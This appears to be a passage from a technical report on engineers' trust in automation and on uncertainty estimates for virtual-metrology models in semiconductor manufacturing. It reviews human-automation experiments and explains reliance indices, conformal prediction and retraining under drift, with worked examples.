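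The researchers then introduced faults. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivered exactly the requested flow, 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the requested flow. The flow display was accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. After at least eight training sessions, each participant ran all nine combinations of pump and display behaviour four times. After every run, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much they trusted the pump.

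The operators in Muir and Moray's experiments based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent equipment. If the same holds in a fab, one absurd prediction for a test wafer could make an engineer doubt the model's predictions for product wafers too.

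The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they watched it. That saves effort while the automation works, but an engineer who has stopped watching will have trouble noticing slow drift.

Jieun Lee recruited twelve male students and excluded three who failed to keep enough milk in the vat. Among the other nine, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that showed random errors. Pump faults had no significant effect on trust, even though a pump that always delivered 10% too much gave lower production scores than one that varied at random. The students apparently reacted more to random display errors than to a steady pump error that lowered their production scores. Nine people are too few to rule out an effect of the pump faults, but a thickness model that has drifted can produce the same kind of steady error.

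Three of the students always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic, whatever the fault, so they must have based their choice on something other than the pump's behaviour.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to follow trust from one trial to the next. In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee found that a fault affected trust for several trials, whether it was brief or lasting. The largest drop came immediately. If the fault continued, operators learned to work around it and regained some, but not all, of their trust.

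Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later put this inertia into a formula. Trust T after trial n is a mixture of the earlier trust and the operator's current belief B about how capable the automation is, plus a random fluctuation ε:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust adjusts to belief. Suppose s is 0.2, trust is 80, and a fault cuts the operator's belief to 40. Leaving out the random part, trust falls to 72 after one trial, 66 after two and 60 after three. Trust recovers just as gradually once her belief improves, so for a while she may trust a repaired system less than its current performance justifies.

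Belief in turn depends on what the operator can see. An air traffic controller can check how well the radar is working even when she isn't relying on it, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. In the model, when the operator switches off a device like the sorter, her belief returns towards her initial opinion. A sceptic who turns off an automatic controller after one fault will therefore stay sceptical, because she sees nothing that could change her mind.

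Virtual metrology is more like the radar, since an engineer can compare its predictions with the gauge's measurements while still basing decisions on the gauge. Parallel running provides weaker evidence about a closed-loop controller's actions. The engineer can log the deposition time the controller would have set, but she can't see the film that time would have produced.

### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

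In Lee and Moray's *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), operators switched to manual control when a fault disabled automatic control. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic. The others continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

This stubbornness depends on more than trust in the automation. John Lee, in his dissertation and in a 1994 journal article of the same title with Moray, proposed that people compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. They tend to use the controller when trust is greater. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The bias term matters because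 some people prefer to do things by hand.

Later evidence supports the idea that trust alone is a poor guide to reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's stated trust and their actual reliance. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and both figures for Muir and Moray, −0.16 and 0.71, came from six people. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was somewhat stronger, at −0.31, so people who trusted a system more tended to monitor it less.

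Patton also compared people's trust in automation with their confidence in themselves in a simulated warehouse. About 150 students matched package codes while a truck filled up, and had to dispatch the truck within three seconds of it becoming full. An automatic alert signaled when the truck was full, but in 15 trials it missed one full truck and gave one false alarm. After trying the task with and without the alert, students chose twice whether to have it on. Those who never chose it had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and the gap was smallest among those who chose it both times. However, Patton asked for the ratings after students chose, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

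Their confidence was also a poor measure of their skill. In the harder version of the task, they dispatched 57% of trucks correctly, compared with 63% in the easier one, but their confidence barely changed. Students who had first done the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with the alert. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue master's thesis, fitted a model to data from 340 participants and likewise found that whether people relied on an autonomous system depended on the combination of trust and self-confidence.

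An engineer who has kept one deposition step stable for 25 years may therefore reject good advice about that step and accept poor advice about one she hardly knows. So a fab that surveys its engineers' trust in AI should also ask how much they trust their own judgement, and compare both answers with wafer measurements.

Workload can make people rely too much on automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while they also steered and managed fuel. When the automation was consistently reliable and people had several jobs to do at once, they missed many of its failures, whereas people whose only job is to monitor catch nearly all of them. Experienced pilots did no better in a later experiment. In another, handing the monitoring task back to people for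 ten minutes helped them notice failures afterwards. A process engineer responsible for dozens of lots also has several jobs to do at once, and a good virtual-metrology model would be consistently reliable. Judging an occasional lot before she sees the prediction might help her in a similar way, but a fab would have to test this.

### A contest to develop an etch recipe

The best-known experiment with process engineers was a game, described in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). The researchers all worked at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines. Developing a recipe for one of these machines is expensive because every trial uses a wafer, machine time and electron microscopy, so they used a simulator instead. Players had to find a recipe that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the right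 shape in silicon dioxide. They submitted one or more recipes at a time and got back measurements and a picture of the hole in cross-section. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six of Lam's process engineers took part, all with doctorates. Three had more than seven years of experience and three had less than one. They changed only one or two parameters at a time in 95% of their choices and submitted four recipes per batch on average. All made quick progress at first, then slowed near the target, where fixing one measurement tended to spoil another. Senior engineers spent about half as much as juniors for the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000.

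Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. The algorithm fits a model to the results so far. For every untried recipe x, this model gives a predicted distance from the target, μ(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x). One of the three algorithms then chose the recipe with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κ × σ(x)

where κ sets how much it favours the unknown. Say κ is 1, and the model puts one recipe 5 units from the target, give or take 1, and another 7 units away, give or take 4. Their scores are 4 and 3, so the algorithm tries the second recipe, although it expects a worse result. If the trial goes badly, it has still learned something about a region it knew little about.

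The algorithms started from 32 random recipes with no information about etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts (100 per algorithm) beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing attempt continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

They then combined the two by giving an algorithm the best engineer's results up to one of five points along her route, labelled A to E, and a narrower range of settings that she considered sensible. The algorithm chose every recipe after that point. Handing over at A, the earliest point, gave the algorithms too little information, and even the more successful ones beat the engineer in only 42% or 43% of attempts. With a handover at C, the best algorithm finished at a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's own trials. Handing over later than C raised the total again.

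The cost therefore forms a V when plotted against the amount of data from the engineer. On the left side, each extra result helps the algorithm more than it costs. On the right, the engineer is already in the slow stage near the target, where her trials cost as much as before but give the algorithm little useful information. Kanarik and colleagues expect the right side to disappear if the target is looser, and to dominate when a process only needs retuning, such as when engineers transfer it to another machine.

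The halved cost needs some qualification. The researchers found point C by trying all five points, whereas an engineer developing a new recipe would have to recognize it during development. The $52,000 is a median, so half of the attempts cost at least that much. The narrower range also accounted for part of the saving: random guessing within it would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% in the full range. However, the batch rules put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because they submitted recipes singly at $2,000 each, including the batch charge, whereas an engineer submitting four at a time paid $1,250 each.

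Kanarik and colleagues thought engineers would find the algorithms' behaviour hard to accept. The algorithms changed many parameters at once and gave no reason, while the engineers changed one or two so that they could explain the result. Submitting one recipe per batch would look wasteful in a real laboratory. The algorithms also made exploratory trials that seemed to sacrifice progress, like the second recipe in the example above, while the engineers moved steadily towards the target. An engineer watching this would be tempted to step in, which could raise the cost, but she would have no guarantee that leaving the algorithm alone would work.

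The game didn't test these expectations, though they are sensible. The algorithms worked from a record of the engineer's trials, and no engineer had to watch the algorithm's moves or decide whether to stop it. The experiment shows what a fab could save if its engineers handed over to the algorithm at the right time, but it didn't test whether they would.

### Handing work to an AI agent in 2026

In 2023, it was fair to test algorithms that knew nothing about plasma chemistry. Kanarik and colleagues already expected that building in such knowledge would let engineers hand over to the algorithm earlier. General-purpose models now learn a good deal of it in training, so the engineer's head start has probably shrunk, though it is hard to guess by how much from the 2023 game. Engineers' attitudes may have changed less. In interviews published three years later, engineers at Infineon still regarded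 recipe development as work for people.

Researchers have also studied when people hand over other kinds of technical work to AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to work on a task that a large US software company had used in hiring data scientists. They had to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, which was stated in the instructions, so participants needed a proxy for leaving.

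Without guidance, the agent tended to build this stand-in from the same variables it then used for the predictions. The resulting model had a reported accuracy of 90% or more, but this figure was meaningless because the calculation was circular. Eleven of the 15 submitted notebooks that contained a trained model had this flaw. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those with data-science expertise more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's assumptions, and they completed less of it.

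Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they delegated, which is a reason for caution about interviews like those at Infineon. Ma and colleagues treat their results as a source of hypotheses, since 20 people is a small sample for comparing levels of expertise. But the flaw could easily turn up in a fab. An engineer might ask an agent for a virtual-metrology model without noticing that one of its inputs was calculated from the measured thickness. The model would look excellent until someone used it on an unmeasured wafer.

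### Heatmaps for factory inspectors and radiologists

The clearest success for explanations came in an electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with an entire shift at a Siemens plant. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of electronic products and reject the defective ones, a task copied from a real job at the plant. This gave 9,600 inspections in total. All workers saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). One of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI located the possible defect. Both groups saw identical scores, so any difference between them had to come from the heatmaps.

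The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of sound cases that people judged correctly and the share of defective or diseased cases that they judged correctly, so people can't score well by approving everything when defects are rare.

| | Siemens workers: score only | Siemens workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
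|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Correct AI outputs that people overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong AI outputs that people overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, workers who saw heatmaps rejected fewer of the AI's correct outputs and caught more of its wrong ones. They found 93% of the defective products, compared with 82% for workers without heatmaps, and took no longer, at about five seconds an image.

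Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done by itself, because they lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right than they gained by correcting its mistakes. A fab that gives a person the final decision, as the Infineon engineers wanted, can therefore make worse decisions than the model alone. Workers who saw heatmaps did better than the AI by 0.7 percentage points on average.

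The radiologists also improved with heatmaps, but only because they accepted more of the AI's correct outputs. They overruled slightly fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% with heatmaps, 57.7% without). Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors. Agreeing more often helped because the AI was usually right. With a worse AI, it could have lowered their accuracy.

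The most likely reason for the contrast is that the Siemens workers can check what the heatmap marks more easily than the radiologists can. A Siemens worker who sees a coloured patch over one corner of a circuit board can compare that corner with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. The heatmap saves her from searching the whole board. A radiologist who looks at the marked area may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel. Deciding which it is remains difficult, and the coloured patch may sway her judgement.

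A predicted film thickness is even harder to check. If the software highlights chamber pressure as the main reason for the prediction, an engineer can confirm that the pressure reading was high, but cannot confirm that the film is thick without taking the measurement the prediction was meant to replace. The Siemens result applies better to alarms that point to one machine, because someone can open the machine and inspect it.

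### Showing how sure the model is

Researchers have tested the kind of confidence measure that the Infineon engineers asked for, though on easier tasks than theirs.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked online participants to guess people's income bracket from a short profile. Participants saw an AI's guess, and some also saw how confident it was. Those who saw the confidence score followed the AI more when the score was high, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. If an AI is right 60% of the time on the cases where its confidence is low, and a person would also be right on 60% of them, using her own guess instead doesn't improve accuracy. A confidence score can improve decisions only if she has a more accurate alternative for those cases.

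A process engineer usually does, because she can send a doubtful lot to be measured. That makes the request more promising than the income experiment suggests, provided the metrology tool has capacity for the extra lots.

Another way to show uncertainty is a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one with a stated probability. The list is longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues compared these lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People made more accurate decisions with the lists that varied in length, which also indicated how difficult each case was.

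*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that on easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing the AI's best guess, and sometimes worse. They helped more with images unlike those in the training data, especially when the sets were small. For thickness, the equivalent of a prediction set is a prediction interval, such as "99 to 103 nanometres". People labelling images can look at the picture to rule out implausible labels, but an engineer has no such way to narrow the interval.

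All of this assumes that the stated confidence is right. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is 90% but it is correct only 70% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and had trouble noticing the miscalibration. When the researchers told them how far off the confidence scores were, people noticed the problem but trusted the AI so little that they ignored good advice too, and their decisions didn't improve. A fab that finds its model is overconfident should therefore correct the intervals before showing them to engineers, rather than rely on a warning beside them.

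The confidence score can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct weakened the effect, but engineers in a fab rarely get such feedback. This complicates the comparison John Lee and Moray described between trust in the machine and self-confidence, because the displayed score can change both.

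### Letting people adjust the answer

People can also abandon a good algorithm too soon. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Participants apparently forgave a person's errors more easily than a model's. Engineers could react the same way during parallel running, which shows them every mistake the model makes. Showing the gauge's or the engineers' own errors next to the model's would help keep them from comparing it with perfection.

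In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers looked for a remedy. Participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to use an imperfect model. They were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and made better forecasts as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, and even a limit of two percentile points made people more willing to use the model. They seemed to want some say in the outcome more than full control of it.

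A fab could easily imitate this. If the software recommends a deposition time of 49.5 seconds, the engineer could be allowed to choose any time from 49.4 to 49.6 seconds. She would probably accept more recommendations, and the limit would keep her from making a good one much worse, but it would also keep her from correcting a bad one. The participants in the forecasting experiments knew nothing important that the model didn't, whereas an engineer may know that a technician replaced the pressure sensor this morning. She then needs to be able to reject the recommendation altogether, and being allowed a small adjustment could make her feel more in control than she is.

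### What remains untested on process engineers

None of these experiments observed a process engineer deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. The engineers at Lam developed recipes on their own, and the Siemens workers were inspectors. Most of the other participants were students or people recruited online. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and studies with them can be tiny. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a thorough test of an AI that recommends actions to power-grid operators. The researchers recorded heart rate, completion time and violations of operating limits, and added questionnaires and an interview, but they reported on only one pilot participant.

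Some of the requests from Infineon do have a counterpart in the experiments, but others don't.

| What the Infineon engineers asked for | Closest experiment | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| A long record of correct outputs | Trust followed faults and recoveries over several trials | Operators of a simulated milk plant |
| A confidence measure | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy: people relied on the AI more selectively, but were no more accurate | Online participants |
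| An explanation that shows where to look | Senoner and colleagues: helped inspectors catch errors, but not radiologists | Factory workers and radiologists |
| A person who makes the final decision | Dietvorst and colleagues: the chance to adjust forecasts increased use | Forecasters without special expertise |
| A data-sufficiency indicator | None of those described here | – |
| Awareness of maintenance, process changes and new products | None of those described here | – |
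| An alert when the model needs re-verification | None of those described here | – |

The last three requests are also the most specific to manufacturing. A photo-labelling task doesn't involve a pump change, and an hour-long experiment can't show whether people still read the alerts after six months. The stakes were also lower than in production, because the milk was simulated and nobody had to explain a scrapped lot at a review meeting.

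A fab could test the data-sufficiency indicator on its own archive. It would take several hundred old lots with known thickness, hide the measurements, and ask engineers to use the model's prediction to decide whether to release each lot or send it for measurement. Half of the engineers would also see how many similar wafers the model had been trained on. If the indicator works, those engineers should send more of the badly predicted lots for measurement without sending more of the accurately predicted ones. The test would need to include lots from just after maintenance and from new recipes, because these are where the model is most likely to make errors that engineers can explain.

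## Tests of uncertainty estimates on production data

The Infineon engineers asked for a confidence measure, which estimates how far off a prediction might be, and a data-sufficiency indicator, which shows whether the model learned from wafers processed under similar conditions. Researchers have proposed methods for both and tried some of them on production data.

Engineers already expect a physical measurement to come with a stated uncertainty. The standard ISO 14253-1 narrows the range of acceptable readings by that amount at each end. If a gauge is accurate to within 0.4 nanometres and the specification is 97 to 103 nanometres, only readings between 97.4 and 102.6 safely pass. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, argues that engineers can apply this rule to predictions only if those come with an uncertainty too. If a prediction's uncertainty were 2.5 nanometres, the fab could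 accept only predictions between 99.5 and 100.5. Most virtual-metrology models give a single number, so engineers can't tell how much to narrow the range.

### The reliance index and the similarity index

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2008) proposed an index for each question in *Evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*. Three of the four researchers hold a patent, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, which gives the formulas.

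The reliance index compares two models of different kinds that learned from the same wafers. One might be a neural network, whose predictions the fab wants to use, and the other a linear regression that serves as a reference. The engineer expresses both predictions as distances from the mean thickness, in standard deviations, and calls them z₁ and z₂. She then centres a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on each. The index is the area the two curves share:

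RI = 2 × [1 − Φ(|z₁ − z₂| / 2)]

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The index is 1 when the predictions coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Suppose the film's thickness has a standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres. If the network predicts 100.0 nanometres and the regression predicts 100.3, they are 0.6 standard deviations apart, and the index is about 0.76. If the regression predicts 101.2, they are 2.4 standard deviations apart, and the index is about 0.23. To set the threshold, the fab chooses the largest error it can tolerate and calculates the index for two predictions that far apart. A tolerance of 1%, or 1 nanometre, gives a threshold of 0.32, so the network's prediction passes in the first case and fails in the second.

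The index depends only on the gap between the two models' predictions, because the overlapping curves always have a width of 1. It therefore measures how closely the models agree, not how uncertain each one is. Models trained on the same wafers can agree on a wrong answer, for example when a replacement pressure sensor reads slightly high and skews both predictions.

Samsung researchers had a similar problem with a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Myung, Jang and colleagues (2021) used one in *A Novel Approach for Semiconductor Etching Process with Inductive Biases* to predict how a recipe etches a trench step by step. The model predicted that the first step would already etch the bottom of the trench, which contradicted what the researchers knew of the process. They considered this a significant fault even allowing for the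 stated uncertainty. The model also predicted that trenches etched in one step would fill up again in a later one. The researchers noticed these errors because they knew the physics, and then rebuilt the model so that etching could only remove material.

The global similarity index compares the wafer's sensor readings with those in the training data. It is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the sensors normally move together:

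GSI = zᵀ R⁻¹ z

Here z lists the readings, each in standard deviations from its training mean, and R contains the correlations between them. For two sensors with correlation r, this becomes

GSI = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose chamber pressure and gas flow have a correlation of 0.8. If both readings for one wafer are two standard deviations above their means, its index is 4.4. If a second wafer's pressure is two standard deviations above the mean and its gas flow is two below, its index is 40, although neither reading looks alarming by itself. The patent sets the threshold at two to three times the largest value among the training wafers. If that value was 10, the threshold would be between 20 and 30, and only the second wafer would exceed it.

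An engineer who copies the method should check its scale. In the patent's worked example, the largest value among 100 training wafers is about 5, but the printed formula with 24 parameters gives those wafers an average of almost 24. The inventors may have divided by the number of parameters. Dividing wouldn't change the ranking of the wafers, but applying the patent's threshold of 15 to undivided values would flag most normal wafers.

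The patent combines the indices into four coloured lights:

| | Readings resemble the training data | Readings don't resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The two models agree | Green: strong confidence in the prediction | Blue: check the unusual sensors before relying on it |
| The two models disagree | Yellow: possibly inaccurate, but the reference model may be at fault | Red: unreliable |

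In the worked example, the model made predictions for 24 wafers from one cassette. Twenty-one got a green light, one got blue and two got red. For one of the red wafers, the 13th parameter stood out in a bar chart of the sensor deviations, which is the kind of indication the Infineon engineers wanted. The chart would be less useful for the wafer with high pressure and low gas flow, since both bars would stop at two. However, the fab hadn't measured any of the 24 wafers, so the example can't show whether the red lights marked bad predictions.

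The indices matter more once a prediction feeds a run-to-run controller. In *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn that an unreliable prediction may do more harm than no prediction, and they build both indices into the feedback loop. That should help with unusual wafers, but it may not help when a chamber changes in a way no sensor records, because the readings would still resemble earlier ones and the two models' predictions would still agree.

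### Turning past errors into an interval

Neither index gives a range in nanometres. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any model. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) credits the method to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer and lists chip manufacturing among its uses. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the engineer takes four steps:

1. She divides the wafers that have both sensor data and a measured thickness into two groups, and fits the model on only one of them.
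2. She lets the model predict the other group, the calibration wafers, and notes how far each prediction is from the measurement, ignoring the sign.
3. She sorts these n errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1.
4. She adds this error to every new prediction, and subtracts it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose a film has a looser specification, 95 to 105 nanometres, and the engineer has 99 calibration wafers. The 90% interval uses the 90th smallest calibration error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 2.5 nanometres, a prediction of 103 gives an interval from 100.5 to 105.5. This crosses the upper limit, so the engineer sends the wafer for measurement. A prediction of 101 gives an interval from 98.5 to 103.5, which is inside the specification.

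If the new wafer comes from the same process as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places the interval contains the true thickness. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof. A poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but they still contain the true thickness 90% of the time.

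That 90% is an average over all the sets of calibration wafers the engineer might have collected, so coverage with any one set may be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage as α(1 − α) / (n + 2), which for 99 errors means a standard deviation of about three percentage points. One chamber's "90%" intervals could easily cover 87% of its wafers and another's 93%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

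Drift is a bigger problem than chance. The proof requires the old and new wafers to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that, in practice, the calibration errors have to represent the errors in later use. Errors from before a pump change may not represent those after it. Wafers from the same lot also tend to share problems, so 99 calibration wafers from four lots contain much less information than 99 wafers from 99 lots.

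The basic method also gives every wafer the same margin. A wafer from a brand-new recipe gets the same 2.5 nanometres as one from a recipe the fab has run for years, so the interval doesn't answer the engineer's question about familiar conditions. A related tool, the conformal p-value, can help with that. She chooses a score for how unusual a wafer is, such as its similarity index, and compares the new wafer with n past wafers that she didn't use to build the index:

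p = (1 + number of past wafers at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

If only one of 99 past wafers was at least as unusual as this one, p is 0.02. An engineer who investigates every wafer with a p-value of 0.02 or less will investigate about 2% of normal wafers. This threshold is easier to defend at a review than one set at two to three times the training maximum.

### Five years of batches at Merck

The most detailed test on production data comes from Merck, which makes chemicals for chip fabs. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Merck, studied about 1,200 batches of one product, made over five years. They used a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict one quality characteristic of each batch from the properties of the raw materials and the conditions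 in the plant. To avoid setting aside calibration batches, they used CV+, a variant of conformal prediction that fits the model several times, each time leaving out some of the batches, and collects the errors on the ones left out.

When Gao and colleagues flagged a batch only if its predicted value was outside the control limits, they caught 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside them. They caught over 80% when they flagged every batch whose 90% interval crossed a limit. The first method caught so few because a random forest averages past outcomes, which pulls its predictions towards the middle, so it seldom predicts an extreme value.

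They don't report how many good batches the intervals flagged, and without that figure nobody can judge the improvement, since flagging every batch would catch all the bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches are out of control and the intervals catch 40 of them. If the intervals also flag 5% of the good batches, there are about 48 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags are right. If they flag 40% of the good batches, there are 380 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten is right. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't calculate the false-alarm rate.

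The width of the intervals suggests that false alarms were not rare. In the study's retraining tests, the intervals settled at about half the width of the control range. For a film with control limits of 98.5 and 101.5 nanometres, each interval would extend 0.75 nanometres either side of the prediction, so every prediction above 100.75 or below 99.25 would raise a flag. If the predictions varied as much as the thickness of a normal film, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres, 13% of them would be flagged. Predictions usually vary less than measurements, so the real figure could be lower.

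The comparison also overstates the benefit of conformal prediction. An engineer could flag every prediction within some fixed distance of a limit, without calculating any intervals, and would catch far more than 1.9% too. A fair test would set that distance so that both methods raise the same number of false alarms, then compare how many bad batches each finds.

Gao and colleagues examined where the intervals fail. They sorted the batches by their actual value into 20 equal groups and calculated coverage for each. Coverage was above the intended 90% in the middle of the range but fell below it close to the control limits, especially near the upper one, where the model's errors were also larger. The overall average can hide much of this variation. If 95% of batches had 93% coverage and the remaining 5% had only 33%, the average would still be 90%. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause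 is that an unrecorded factor affects the product near the limits, and no statistical method can recover it from the existing data.

They conclude that the intervals are conservative for Merck's intended use of the model. Merck would choose combinations of raw materials with a predicted value in the centre of the control range, where coverage was above 90%. But the coverage figures group batches by actual value, so a batch with a predicted value in the centre and an actual value near the upper limit counts in the group near the limit. To support their conclusion, they would need to group the batches by predicted value and check coverage again.

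### Retraining as the process drifts

Merck's process changed during the five years. One supplier moved production of a raw material to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches, and the process also drifted more slowly. Gao and colleagues compared models that were never retrained with models retrained every 100 batches or every five batches. They called an error mediocre if it was more than a quarter of the control range, and poor if it was more than half. If the average error is more than half the range, even batches predicted to be in the exact centre would often be out of control.

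Without retraining, many errors were larger than the whole control range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only a little. After the sudden change, retraining every five batches cut mediocre predictions by about half and poor ones by 25% to 30%. Under gradual drift, it cut poor predictions by only 10% to 15%. Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues mention a reduction of about 80% in out-of-range predictions, based on plots of individual batches, but don't explain the difference. The smaller figures come from their broader benchmark and seem safer to rely on.

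Retraining can also make predictions worse. Under gradual drift, a model retrained every 100 batches on only the latest 100 sometimes made more bad predictions than one that was never retrained. If those 100 batches were unrepresentative, they would shape the model's predictions for months.

Gao and colleagues advise against retuning the forest's settings, such as tree depth, at every update. Retuning took 40% to 60% longer and hardly affected mediocre predictions. It did improve poor predictions, the ones that let a bad batch through, by 10 to 20 percentage points, though with more variation. Gao and colleagues also say that retuning takes little computing, with around 100 batches to learn from and fewer than ten new ones a week. Engineers who worry mainly about large errors might reasonably choose to retune at every update.

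An earlier study, *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012), supports updating models regularly. Using data from an industrial etch chamber, it found that models continually refitted on a moving window of recent wafers gave useful estimates of the etch rate through several maintenance events and many thousands of wafers.

All of this depends on fresh measurements. Merck had quality results for its past batches, whereas a fab that measures one lot in five would have to process 25 lots to get five new results. It would also need a way to requalify the updated model. If the fab measured less because it had the model, it would also slow the updates that keep the model accurate.

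Retraining also improved the intervals. Coverage was too low in models that Gao and colleagues never retrained, and it rose towards 90% when they retrained every five batches. They suggest tracking coverage over the most recent batches as a check on the model, which could provide the re-verification alert that the Infineon engineers asked for. They propose an alert when coverage falls below the confidence level. However, over 50 batches, a 90% interval that is working correctly would fall below 90% coverage by chance 38% of the time. An alert at ten or more misses would reduce the false alarm rate to about 2%, but at Merck's three or four batches a week, it takes more than three months to collect 50.

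### When it pays to skip a measurement

An interval is useful only if it changes what the engineer does. Suppose it costs €50 to measure a lot and €20,000 to miss a fault (both figures are illustrative). If the probability of a fault is p, skipping the measurement has an expected cost of p × €20,000. It pays only if

p < 50 / 20,000 = 0.25%

or one lot in 400.

A 90% interval can't show that the risk is this low. Even when the whole interval lies within the specification, the method allows 10% of true values to fall outside the interval, which is 40 times the acceptable risk. Many of those values would still be within the specification, but the interval doesn't show how many.

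She could ask for a much higher level, such as 99.75%. If the only danger is a film that is too thick, she needs only an upper bound. She subtracts each prediction from its measurement, keeping the sign this time, sorts the differences, and picks the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up. With fewer than 399 past errors, this position is past the end of the list and the bound is infinite. With exactly 399, the largest difference on record sets the bound, so one faulty gauge reading could make it too high to be useful.

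Even 399 past errors may not be enough, because the guarantee is again an average over possible calibration sets. There is about a 37% chance (0.9975³⁹⁹) that the true risk of exceeding the largest past error is above 0.25%. To be 95% sure that it isn't, she would need about 1,200 errors, roughly the number of batches Merck made in five years.

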